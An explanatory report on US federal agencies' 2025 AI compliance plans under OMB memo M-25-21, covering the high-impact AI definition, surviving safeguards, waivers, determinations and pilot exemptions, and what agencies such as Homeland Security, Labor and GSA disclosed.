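# US federal agencies' 2025 AI compliance plans under OMB Memorandum M-25-21

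## What are the 2025 compliance plans, and what did agencies have to put in them?

The 2025 AI compliance plans are public documents in which US federal agencies explain how they will follow the White House's rules on their own use of artificial intelligence. The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to federal agencies. They apply to government uses of AI, such as screening benefits claims for fraud, and not to private companies' AI. The plans were due on 30 September 2025.

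The current rules are in M-25-21, an OMB memo called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which OMB's director, Russell Vought, signed on 3 April 2025. It replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's March 2024 memo on the same subject. The change began with Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025. Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, that revocation did not affect what agencies had done under Biden's order. E.O. 14179 started the review of those actions.

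When the White House (2025) announced M-25-21 and a companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said agencies had fallen behind "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Readers can partly check this claim against the plans, because OMB asked agencies to name their own barriers.

In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress required OMB to issue a memo on agency use of AI and required agencies to respond with a plan. According to OMB, each agency must produce a plan within 180 days of the memo or any update to it, and then every two years until 2036. Agencies that wrote plans for M-24-10 in 2024 therefore had to write new ones a year later.

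### Who owes a plan, and for which AI

M-25-21 applies to almost the whole executive branch, including independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. It exempts the Federal Election Commission, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), the local governments of the US territories and Washington, DC, and government-owned sites that contractors run, such as defense laboratories. An agency that neither uses AI nor expects to can send OMB a signed letter instead of a plan. The letter must describe how the agency checked and how often it will check again. If the agency later uses AI or expects to, it has 180 days to produce a plan.

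OMB's memo also excludes some kinds of AI work. The biggest exclusion is AI that is part of a national security system, which other policies govern. The memo doesn't cover basic or applied research either, unless the researchers are building a particular application for the agency to use. It also excludes the rules an agency writes for other people's AI and the testing standards it develops for general use.

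The last exclusion is narrow. The memo does not apply when an agency examines an AI tool because it suspects that the tool violates the law, but it does apply when the agency uses that tool to investigate someone else.

OMB's table of required actions does not exempt the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies from the compliance plan requirement. But intelligence agencies do not have to apply the memo's safeguards or publish an inventory of their AI uses, and the Department of Defense does not have to inventory individual uses.

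### The officials and the deadlines

Every agency had to name a Chief AI Officer (CAIO) within 60 days. Agencies can give the role to an existing official, such as the chief information officer, if that person has "significant expertise in AI". The CAIO advises the agency head, maintains the inventory of AI uses, and sets up the process for deciding which uses are "high-impact". A use is high-impact, and needs extra safeguards, if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights, safety or certain other interests. Only the CAIO can waive a safeguard, and that power cannot be delegated.

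The two dozen or so large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act (the "CFO Act agencies") also had to have an AI governance board within 90 days. These agencies include the cabinet departments and bodies such as NASA. A deputy secretary or equivalent chairs the board, and the CAIO is vice-chair. Its members must include people responsible for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, as well as IT, budget and legal staff. An agency can use an existing committee as its board. But Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reported that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, a CFO Act agency, was still calling for a board there in September 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

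The CFO Act agencies also had to write an AI strategy, which is easy to confuse with the compliance plan because both were due on the same day. In the strategy, an agency explains how it will get more use out of AI. The agency lists its most important current and planned uses, assesses its "AI maturity", and describes how it will improve its data, infrastructure and workforce. The compliance plan, which small agencies also had to write, explains how an agency will follow the memo.

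| Date | What was due | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2025 | M-25-21 | OMB |
| 2 June 2025 | Chief AI Officer in place | Every agency |
| 2 July 2025 | AI governance board | CFO Act agencies |
| 30 September 2025 | Compliance plan | Every agency |
| 30 September 2025 | AI strategy | CFO Act agencies |
| 29 December 2025 | Updated internal policies and a generative AI policy | Every agency |
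| 3 April 2026 | Documented safeguards for high-impact AI; public summaries of waivers | Every agency outside the intelligence community |

### What OMB asked

OMB's template for the plans is dated 16 September 2025, two weeks before the plans were due. In it, OMB (2025) asked agencies thirteen questions under three headings.

Under "Driving AI Innovation", agencies had to describe the barriers to their responsible use of AI and what they were doing about them. They also had to explain how they shared code, models and data internally, and how they were building AI skills.

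Agencies had to answer four questions under "Improving AI Governance." The first three were about which offices sit on the agency's governance board and whether the board consults outsiders, how the agency is bringing older policies into line with M-25-21, and whether it has guidance on generative AI. The fourth was about the AI use case inventory, the list of AI applications that most agencies send to OMB and publish each year. Agencies had to say how they collect entries from all their bureaus and make sure nothing is missing.

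The remaining six questions come under "Fostering Public Trust in Federal Use of AI". Agencies had to say how they decide that a use is high-impact, whether they have their own criteria for waivers, and how they issue, track and revoke waivers. They also had to say how they will document that the safeguards are in place, keep non-compliant high-impact AI away from the public, and shut down any such system that reaches the public.

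All thirteen questions are about procedure, so a plan is decent evidence that an agency has a process but very weak evidence that the process works. OMB did not ask for test results or finished impact assessments, and it told agencies to report their compliance on individual uses "separately, through the annual AI use case inventory". Plans were also due six months before the safeguards were, so an agency could answer every question well without yet having a single safeguard running. The Labor Department, for instance, described a form on which staff record how a high-impact use meets the requirements, but not what any completed form contains.

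The Defense Department has no public inventory of its individual AI uses, so the only evidence available to outsiders is its summaries of waivers and similar decisions.

OMB's template did not force agencies to be specific, as the plan from the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA) shows. CSOSA, a small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, reproduced OMB's questions and typed its replies underneath. When asked how it would document and validate the safeguards, it described how it would waive them. When asked what stops non-compliant AI from reaching the public, it said it would send staff guidance about the memo. That answer used the terms "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", which M-25-21 had dropped, and cited sections 4(d) and 3(a)(v) of M-25-21, neither of which exists. Most likely, someone carried text over from the 2024 plan.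 CSOSA reported that it had no AI deployed to the public, so these answers mattered little, and larger agencies wrote more careful ones.

### Who published

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, published the best early count in *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump*. Its reporters searched for the documents after the deadline and found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies. They found neither document for nine of the CFO Act agencies, and only a strategy for the Department of Agriculture and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That leaves about thirteen of these large agencies, a little over half, with a plan online.

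A government shutdown partly explains the missing documents. It began the day after the plans were due and lasted until 12 November. NASA and the Justice Department both mentioned it when FedScoop asked about their documents, and Justice and Defense said they were working to post at a later date. But agencies had known about the deadline since April, although OMB's late template probably made it harder to meet. CSOSA's plan was digitally signed on 3 October, so at least one agency finished a few days late, during the shutdown. FedScoop's count covers a single point in time, so it doesn't distinguish agencies that were late from agencies that never published.

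The plans became one of the few places to find out who agencies' Chief AI Officers are, because the federal website AI.gov no longer lists them. FedScoop learned from the plans that the chief information officers of Homeland Security and of Housing and Urban Development were also serving as Chief AI Officers, and that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had only an acting one.

### The barriers agencies named

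Agencies mostly reported the same obstacles as in 2024. FedScoop found that they cited poor or inaccessible data, inadequate IT infrastructure, a shortage of people with AI skills, and limited resources. Five agencies cited problems with both data and infrastructure: Energy, Homeland Security, Transportation, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the Social Security Administration.

Some agencies barely changed the wording from their 2024 plans. Energy repeated its complaints almost verbatim, including one that staff could not use the latest AI tools because the services were still waiting for approval under FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud products. GSA and the Department of Veterans Affairs also reused their earlier language about data. The reason for the repetition is unclear. Old data systems don't get fixed in a year, so the same answers may still be true,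 but copying last year's paragraph is also the quickest way to fill in a template.

A few agencies reported new barriers, including Transportation and Homeland Security, which had named none in 2024. Transportation blamed "structural impediments to execution" rather than a lack of ideas, and pointed to computing tools, data that was not ready for AI, and its own security and compliance processes. Interior reported that people meant different things by "AI", which had caused "skepticism and confusion" among staff, and promised an education programme with examples from the department's own work. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA) said they faced no specific barriers, though CSOSA also mentioned competition for money and staff.

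These answers give the official diagnosis limited support. Energy's wait for FedRAMP approvals and Transportation's compliance processes are bureaucratic obstacles of the kind Barbaccia had in mind. But a more permissive memo does little about bad data or missing skills, and cheap access to models doesn't fix them either. By then, GSA had signed deals under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others offered agencies their models for a dollar or less. At least seven of the plans mentioned these deals, GSA's model-testing platform or GSA itself.

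### Whether the memo still stands

An update to M-25-21 would require every agency to revise its plan within 180 days. OMB does not appear to have issued one in 2026. In July 2026, its website still listed M-25-21, and no memo listed through 24 June had a title suggesting a replacement. The most closely related memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), covers contract terms for large language models and expires after two years.

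Agencies were still working from M-25-21 in the months that followed. In late August, OPM told agencies how the high-impact category applies to recruitment, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). In October, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Homeland Security had revised its internal AI directive and added language that follows M-25-21 on sharing code and models.

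According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and agencies are now supposed to write "super intelligence". Dickey, in *AI by any other name*, noted that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. If OMB reissued M-25-21 just to change the term, the phrase "any update", read literally, would require every agency to write another plan. Otherwise the next plans are due at the end of September 2027.

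## What counts as high-impact AI, and which safeguards survived?

M-25-21's safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, so a lot depends on what falls in that category. OMB defines it as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests:

1. a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
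2. their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
3. their access to essential government services or resources
4. people's health and safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and information that the government marks as sensitive or classified

The Biden-era memo M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), used two categories. "Rights-impacting" AI corresponds roughly to the first three interests and "safety-impacting" AI to the other three. Friedler and Selbst (2025) conclude in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the two memos cover largely the same AI. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 while working in the Biden White House, so she had no obvious reason to play down the differences.

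The old safety category included harm to the climate or environment and named voting infrastructure, but the new definition mentions neither. The old category also covered decisions with the "potential" to affect safety significantly, and OMB dropped the word "potential."

### The "principal basis" test

The Trump administration kept the "principal basis" test from M-24-10, in which OMB had told agencies to ask whether the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. Neither memo defines the phrase. In a footnote to M-25-21, OMB adds only that AI can be part of a high-stakes process without being high-impact, if its output isn't a principal basis for the result.

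An agency can't take a system out of the high-impact category just by having a person make the final decision. According to OMB, AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action". This is sensible, since an official who accepts nearly everything the software recommends adds little oversight.

But OMB did change how the test works in practice. Both memos list uses of AI that OMB presumes need safeguards. Under M-24-10, the presumption applied to any listed use in which AI could "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Only the agency's Chief AI Officer could then remove the use from the category, after a documented risk assessment. M-25-21's list covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Under a literal reading, a tool that strongly influences a decision without being a principal basis for it never triggers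 the presumption, so nobody has to document why it is exempt.

In its August 2026 hiring guidance, *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process*, OPM accepts that human oversight by itself does not exempt a use of AI. But it argues that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the AI's work, that review supplies "the decision's own justification", so the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision.

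According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM concluded that AI for evaluating applicants or checking files before a job offer usually isn't high-impact, even though OMB's list of such uses includes pre-employment screening. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the guidance was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told FedScoop that clearer instructions were a positive step. But he objected that AI could summarise and recommend candidates, greatly affecting who gets the job, without being subject to the safeguards. His objection seems right. OPM's argument depends on officials actually reviewing candidates independently, and a manager with hundreds of applications and a ranked list may not do so. The safeguards include training and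 monitoring that could reveal this problem, but they don't apply once the agency decides the tool isn't high-impact.

### The uses OMB presumes to be high-impact

M-24-10's lists had 28 entries, 14 for safety and 14 for rights, with one healthcare entry appearing in both. M-25-21 lists 15. Much of the reduction comes from merging entries, and none of the 15 covers a wholly new subject.

| Subject in M-25-21's list | Change from M-24-10 |
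|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, emergency services, fire and food safety, traffic control | Kept in more general terms, without naming dams, power grids or nuclear reactors; adds government facilities |
| Movement of robots, vehicles and industrial equipment | Kept, but only where it could cause significant injury |
| Attack and active defense | Reworded, with a similar injury condition |
| Hazardous chemicals and biological agents | Kept; adds their use |
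| Design and testing of equipment or structures that would be dangerous if they failed | Kept; adds public infrastructure |
| Healthcare | Kept, but no longer names suicide, addiction or mental health |
| Access to government facilities and their security | Kept |
| Sanctions, trade and export controls | Kept |
| Limits on protected speech | Kept |
| Law enforcement | Mostly kept, including facial recognition and crime forecasts; drops prison monitoring, predicting victims and forensic genetics |
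| Immigration | Narrowed to risk assessments of foreign nationals; drops migration forecasts and border-access decisions based on biometrics or social media |
| One-to-many biometric identification in public spaces | Kept |
| Benefits and services, including fraud detection | Kept; takes in loans and public housing from other entries |
| Employment | Narrowed to federal employment; drops workplace surveillance, adds reassigning workers |
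| Translation | Kept; now covers some live interpretation even when a human interpreter is present |

OMB dropped several subjects from the list entirely. Brookings noted that the list no longer covers election infrastructure or the copying of a person's likeness without consent, and Friedler and Selbst pointed to the removal of elections and education. OMB also removed industrial emissions and waste, the detection of emotions or deception, and decisions about adoption, child custody and the protection of elderly or disabled people. It removed most of the housing and finance entries too, including tenant screening, mortgage underwriting, credit scores and the choice of whom to audit.

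A use that is no longer on the list can still be high-impact, because OMB says the list isn't exhaustive and that the definition determines which uses qualify. For example, if the Education Department used a model to decide who gets student aid, the model would still affect access to education. But OMB no longer presumes that such a model is high-impact, so the department wouldn't have to explain in writing why it isn't. The definition is less likely to cover uses involving industrial emissions, since it no longer mentions the environment.

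### The safeguards

M-24-10 had fifteen minimum practices. Nine applied to both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and six applied only to rights-impacting AI. Agencies had to implement them by 1 December 2024 unless they had a waiver or an extension, so many of the practices should already have been in use when OMB replaced the memo four months later. M-25-21 has seven practices, which apply to all high-impact AI.

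| M-24-10 practice | Applied to | Under M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Both categories | Kept |
| Testing in a real-world context | Both | Kept, with less detail |
| Independent evaluation | Both | Becomes part of the impact assessment |
| Ongoing monitoring | Both | Kept |
| Human review of risks at least once a year | Both | "Periodic", with no fixed interval |
| Mitigation of new risks | Both | Becomes part of monitoring |
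| Training for operators | Both | Kept |
| Human oversight and fail-safes | Both | Kept |
| Public notice and plain-language documentation | Both | Removed as a practice, though inventories continue |
| Testing for disparities between demographic groups | Rights-impacting | Removed |
| Consultation with affected communities and the public | Rights-impacting | Reduced to an option to submit feedback |
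| Monitoring for discrimination | Rights-impacting | Becomes part of general monitoring |
| Notice to people harmed by a decision | Rights-impacting | Removed |
| Human review and appeals | Rights-impacting | Kept |
| Opt-out in favour of a human | Rights-impacting | Removed |

Some surviving practices changed little. Under both memos, for example, an agency that can't see a vendor's code or data must test the product another way, such as by querying it and studying the outputs. OMB also expanded the impact assessment, which must now include a cost analysis, a schedule for reassessment and a comparison with the agency's existing process.

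Merging the categories extended some protections. Agencies previously had to offer appeals only for rights-impacting AI, but they must now offer them, "when appropriate", to people affected by any high-impact AI.

M-25-21 weakened other practices. M-24-10 required operator training to address "automation bias", the tendency to favour a computer's suggestions over contradictory information, but M-25-21 doesn't mention the bias. Agencies previously had to consult affected communities, and now must give users and the public a way to send feedback "where appropriate".

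The change to independent evaluation matters more. M-24-10 required someone outside the development team to check that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks. Under M-25-21, an independent reviewer comments on the impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk receives the comments but can go ahead despite any objections.

In its 2024 memo, M-24-10, OMB told agencies not to use AI if its benefits "do not meaningfully outweigh the risks". M-25-21 has no such rule. Instead, an official signs the impact assessment to accept the risk, without having to find that the benefits outweigh it. The signature makes one person accountable, which M-24-10's wording did not. OMB wants agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level".

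OMB still requires agencies to safely discontinue a high-impact use that doesn't comply with the minimum practices, and to stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible". But it leaves agencies to decide what counts as proper mitigation.

### What remains on discrimination

M-25-21 still deals with discrimination, though less thoroughly than before. When applicable, an impact assessment must describe any data about legally protected groups and cover plans to mitigate expected harms "such as unlawful discrimination". Agencies must also monitor, where feasible, for effects that may violate civil rights laws.

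Under M-24-10, agencies had to test rights-impacting AI for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, check whether a model could use other information as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, and mitigate harmful bias even when it wasn't illegal. Friedler and Selbst found that the words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear in M-25-21. They acknowledge that OMB also wanted a shorter document (about 9,700 words, down from 14,700), which makes some cuts hard to interpret, but they think OMB probably weakened the discrimination protections on purpose.

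A small change in OMB's wording on discrimination supports them. M-24-10's list of things that create risk included AI outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect". The matching line in M-25-21 covers outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic" and doesn't mention effects.

A model can put a group at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. US law calls this "disparate impact", and distinguishes it from "disparate treatment", which means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race. Friedler and Selbst argue that disparate impact is much more important for algorithms. In Executive Order 14281, President Trump rejected disparate impact as a theory of discrimination and called it unconstitutional, which Friedler and Selbst say misstates current law. An agency that follows the order could therefore find a large gap between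 groups and conclude that it isn't unlawful discrimination.

### Example: a model that flags fraudulent claims

Suppose an agency uses a model to give each disability claim a fraud score, and stops payment on claims above a threshold until an investigator has looked at them. Both memos cover this model because fraud detection is on both lists and a high score is enough to stop someone's payments.

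If payments continue and the score only determines which files an investigator opens, the model would probably still "significantly influence" the outcome under M-24-10, so the presumption would apply. Under M-25-21, the agency could argue that any penalty is based on the investigator's findings, not the score. One could reply that opening an investigation also has a significant effect on the claimant, and that the score is the main reason for opening it. M-25-21 doesn't specify whether the decision that counts is the investigation or the penalty.

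The version that stops payments needs safeguards under either memo. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of honest claims overall, but 6% of those from one ethnic group. M-24-10 required the agency to test for such gaps and to check whether something like a ZIP code was standing in for ethnicity. If the agency couldn't adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions. M-25-21 requires the agency to test the model and watch for violations of civil rights law, but the agency could plausibly do both without calculating error rates by ethnic group.

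Suppose a fraud-detection model flags an honest claimant and the agency stops her payments. M-24-10 required the agency to tell her that the use of AI had led to the decision, how to contact the agency, and about any right to appeal. OMB gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example of when to give this notice, although an agency could delay it during an active investigation. M-25-21 still requires human review and a chance to appeal. Other laws may require the agency to explain that it has stopped her payments, but M-25-21 doesn't require it to mention the model, so she could go through an appeal without knowing that there was a score to challenge.

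The loss of the opt-out makes no difference to her, because the old rules in M-24-10 did not require one for AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud.

### The 2025 debate over continuity

When OMB released M-25-21, the White House presented it as a break with the Biden administration's "risk-averse approach". In a fact sheet, it promised to end "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and said that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT, without new layers of approval. Uses of AI that needed "heightened due diligence" would fall into a single high-impact category. The White House also said the memo kept strong protections for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

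This is a reasonable argument for merging two overlapping categories and removing duplicate monitoring rules, but a weaker one for removing other safeguards outright. The fact sheet gives no specific reason for dropping notice, opt-outs or disparity testing, so it is hard to tell whether OMB found them too burdensome or objected to them in principle.

Brookings saw much less of a break, arguing in May 2025 that OMB had chosen to reinforce the existing system instead of dismantling it, and that agencies' earlier work, such as hiring AI experts and cataloguing systems, would keep its value. Friedler and Selbst also found the continuity more striking than the changes. In their view, any administration needs a document that turns broad principles into steps that very different agencies can follow, so a new one has good reason to keep the structure even when it changes the policy.

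A month before M-25-21 came out, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2025) and twelve other groups wrote to OMB asking it to keep M-24-10's protections. They appealed to the administration's own priorities, arguing that harmful AI wastes taxpayers' money. They also pointed out that Trump's 2020 order on federal AI, E.O. 13960, directed agencies to seek uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". They cited the AI in Government Act too, in which Congress asked OMB for guidance on mitigating "any discriminatory impact or bias", a broader phrase than M-25-21's "unlawful discrimination".

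The coalition got part of what it wanted. OMB kept the public inventories, testing, monitoring and human review, but reduced independent review to comments on an assessment. It dropped the opt-out, the notice to people harmed by a decision and the rule that benefits must outweigh risks. That rule is no longer one of the minimum practices, but it remains a general principle under E.O. 13960, which is still in force and which OMB tells agencies to follow.

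The safeguards governing agencies' internal work mostly survived. There was less continuity for the public, because the removed safeguards include those that required agencies to tell people AI was involved and to let some of them choose a human instead.

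## How can a use case escape the safeguards, and what did agencies disclose?

M-25-21 gives agencies three ways to run consequential AI without some or all of the seven minimum practices. An official can determine that a use isn't high-impact, even though it is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be. The Chief AI Officer (CAIO) can waive particular practices for a high-impact use. Or the agency can run the use as a pilot.

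| | Determination | Waiver | Pilot exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the CAIO | The CAIO, who can't delegate it | The CAIO, who certifies the pilot |
| On what grounds | The use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact | A practice would increase overall risk or block critical operations | The pilot is limited in scale and duration |
| What the use escapes | All seven practices | Only the practices the CAIO waives | All seven, except "where practicable" |
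| When OMB hears | If it asks | Within 30 days | No separate report |
| What the public should see | A summary with the justification | A summary with the justification | An inventory entry marked as a pilot |

### Determinations

For example, OMB presumes that a tool that helps investigators identify criminal suspects is high-impact. An official who reviews the tool's output and how staff use it may conclude that the output isn't a principal basis for any decision with serious effects. If the official documents this finding and notifies the CAIO, the agency then doesn't have to apply any of the seven practices to the tool. The finding doesn't need the CAIO's approval, but the CAIO must keep a central record and can overrule the finding at any time. OMB receives the document only on request.

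M-24-10 set stricter requirements for this decision. The CAIO had to make it personally, based on a risk assessment, and send OMB the justification and evidence within 30 days. The CAIO also had to reassess the decision if conditions changed significantly and certify every year that it was still valid. M-25-21 keeps the central record and the duty to publish a summary, but drops the other requirements.

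The change is defensible because a department with dozens of presumed uses could overload one official, and the staff who work with a tool often know best how much its output influences decisions. But OMB doesn't define "appropriate agency official" or require that person to be independent of the project, so the official could be the manager who wants the tool. Nobody has to revisit a determination either, so it can stay in force after the facts behind it change, for example if staff gradually stop checking a tool's suggestions because they are usually right.

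### Waivers

A waiver takes more work because the CAIO must assess the risks of the specific system and find in writing that following a practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The CAIO must then report the waiver to OMB with the evidence, reassess it after significant changes, and certify each year that it is still valid. M-25-21 sets no maximum length, so a CAIO could keep renewing a waiver. But a waiver exempts the system only from the practices it names. If a CAIO waived independent review, for instance, the agency would still have to test and monitor the system and offer appeals.

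*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the policy research group Federation of American Scientists (FAS), argues that the "unacceptable impediment" ground for a waiver is "a broader, more permissive standard than under Biden". This is wrong, because the Biden-era memo, M-24-10, has the same two grounds in the same words, gave the decision to the same official, and required the same 30-day report to OMB. Brookings was right to describe the waiver process as retained. Langevin's claim that agencies now have more discretion overall is better supported, but the extra discretion comes from determinations and pilots.

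M-25-21 tightened the rules in one respect by offering no extensions. Under M-24-10, an agency that couldn't meet the deadline for a particular use could ask OMB for up to another year if it explained why and described how it was limiting the risks. Under M-25-21, an agency that was behind in April 2026 had to stop using the AI, waive the missing practices, or determine that the use didn't need them.

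A determination is by far the easiest way to keep a system running. It takes one written notice and exempts the system from all seven practices, whereas a waiver of even one practice takes a risk assessment, a report to OMB and yearly renewal. If agencies respond to that difference, we would expect many determinations and very few waivers, which roughly matches their disclosures so far.

### Pilots

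The pilot exemption is new in M-25-21 and lets agencies try a system on real cases, with real consequences, before the safeguards are in place. M-24-10 exempted AI that an agency was only evaluating for purchase, or running under controlled conditions to carry out the required tests.

The CAIO must certify that the pilot can go ahead and keep a central record of the certification. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed decision. The agency should also apply the minimum practices where practicable. A six-week trial at one office clearly meets the "limited scale and duration" requirement, but OMB gives no figure for it, so it's unclear whether a year-long trial in five cities would.

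Some exemption of this kind makes sense, because an agency can't learn how a tool performs in practice without using it, and a full impact assessment could cost more than a small trial. The opt-out is the weak point, because although a benefits applicant can decline to use an experimental chatbot, a driver can't opt out of being scanned by an experimental licence plate reader.

### What agencies have to publish

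M-25-21 requires each agency to publish a summary of every determination and every waiver, with the justification, or to state publicly that it has none. OMB promised detailed instructions for these summaries, but its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) provides them only for waivers. The CAIO completes an online form within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, and agencies had to post summaries of their active waivers by 3 April 2026. If a use is too sensitive to list, the agency must still publish the number of uses with waivers and the number of practices it waived for each. The guidance sets no procedure or date for publishing summaries of determinations.

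The annual inventories partly fill this gap. Agencies had to submit their 2025 inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and publish them by 28 January 2026. They could leave out uses that the law protects from disclosure, but they couldn't leave out uses to conceal violations or avoid embarrassment. One multiple-choice field records whether each use is high-impact. In Homeland Security's inventory, one of the answers is "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", so readers can count these determinations. DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial site that presents the department's inventories, also describes a field for the reasoning behind each classification, but OMB's list of inventory fields doesn't include one.

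An inventory also includes less information about a use once it leaves the high-impact category. OMB requires answers about testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for fully deployed high-impact uses. An agency can leave those answers blank for a pilot, so outsiders can't tell which practices it found "practicable".

The gap matters most at the Defense Department, which has no public inventory where it could mark a determination. In its 2025 instructions, OMB asks the department only about waivers, although M-25-21 still requires it to publish summaries of both determinations and waivers.

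### The processes in the plans

*Department of Labor Compliance Plan*, by the department's CAIO, Mangala Kuppa, describes one of the stricter processes. Her office analyses each use with the staff who want it, then takes the findings to other offices, including civil rights, privacy and legal. For a high-impact use, the CAIO and the agency within Labor that wants the tool must both sign the risk rating. If they can't agree, the department doesn't authorise the use. When the CAIO's office helped to build a tool, an outside auditor checks its compliance. M-25-21 doesn't require any of this for a determination, so Labor has kept a check that OMB dropped.

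According to FedScoop, Transportation has a Safety, Rights, and Security Review Committee that advises its chief data and AI officer on possible serious effects and reports to the department's AI governance board. A mandatory database tracks its determinations, waivers and plans for reducing risk. Energy set up a High-Impact AI Working Group, which wrote a checklist for classifying uses. At Homeland Security, the chief AI officer consults the relevant component's senior AI official before deciding on a waiver, records the risk assessment, and reviews the waiver each year.

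The General Services Administration's (GSA) *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025) requires staff who want a waiver to submit a risk assessment to the CAIO and to the agency's data and AI board, and both must approve it. The plan also keeps several safeguards that OMB had dropped, including plain-language public notice and, for an undefined group of "higher-impact" uses, notice to people harmed and opt-outs where practicable. It's hard to tell whether GSA chose to keep these or copied them from its old plan, since one heading still refers to "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. The plan also keeps M-24-10's exemption for AI that the agency is only evaluating for purchase, though the main text of M-25-21 doesn't include that exemption.

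Some agencies had not yet written a procedure for waivers. The Securities and Exchange Commission said only that it "plans to develop a process." The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promised in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) to develop one during fiscal years 2025 and 2026. Fiscal 2026 ended almost six months after the safeguards were due, so HHS could have kept this promise and still had no process when it was most likely to need waivers. It did commit to stopping any high-impact AI that wasn't compliant by the deadline.

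Seventeen of the 20 plans that FedScoop reviewed described how the agency would handle waivers, and none reported granting one. Labor, Veterans Affairs, the Export-Import Bank and CSOSA (the probation agency for Washington, D.C.) said they had found no use that needed a waiver. GSA said it had issued none, although Langevin lists its waivers as "undisclosed". Agencies had little reason to grant waivers yet, because the deadline was still six months away.

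### Homeland Security's determinations

Homeland Security has disclosed the most about determinations. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active high-impact uses in the department's January inventory, and 46 that the department had presumed were high-impact but determined were not. These determinations exempted almost half of the 97 uses from the safeguards. Many of the 46 belonged to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

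For most of them, the department reasoned that the AI only supported a decision. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to help deportation officers extract information from records such as rap sheets and warrants. The department said the tool's outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and aren't a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on individuals. Varoon Mathur, a former senior AI adviser at OMB, called the classification "jarring".

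The department's argument is consistent with OMB's definition if officers decide whom to arrest on other grounds. But the address can determine which door they knock on, and a wrong address affects whoever lives there. As with the fraud score, whether the definition applies depends on which decision counts, and M-25-21 doesn't settle that.

Other agencies' inventories suggest they apply the test very differently. FedScoop found that HHS listed only two high-impact uses, less than 1% of its inventory, compared with 23% at Homeland Security and 59% at Veterans Affairs. Some variation is expected because the agencies do different work, but the gap between HHS and Veterans Affairs is hard to explain by mission alone, since both do a lot of healthcare work.

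### Changes around the April 2026 deadline

After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that most inventories didn't mention waivers, and that a few listed them as an option that was never used.

The Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. The waiver excuses a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. Staff use the tool to search documents for lessons learned, and Energy classifies it as not high-impact, so it shouldn't need a waiver. Energy may have been applying the safeguards voluntarily, or one of the entries may be a mistake. Either way, this waiver is weak evidence of how agencies use waivers for AI that seriously affects people.

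Energy also reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. These are general-purpose tools, so the original label may well have been overcautious. The Environmental Protection Agency made the same change to an AI-powered records management system. Both changes came in the April updates, when a high-impact label would have required the agencies to show their safeguards, though neither change looks alarming.

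Veterans Affairs moved four deployed high-impact uses back to pre-deployment or into retirement and kept 90 deployed. If it actually switched the four off, it did what OMB requires for AI that doesn't comply. An inventory can't confirm this, because it records only the status the agency reports.

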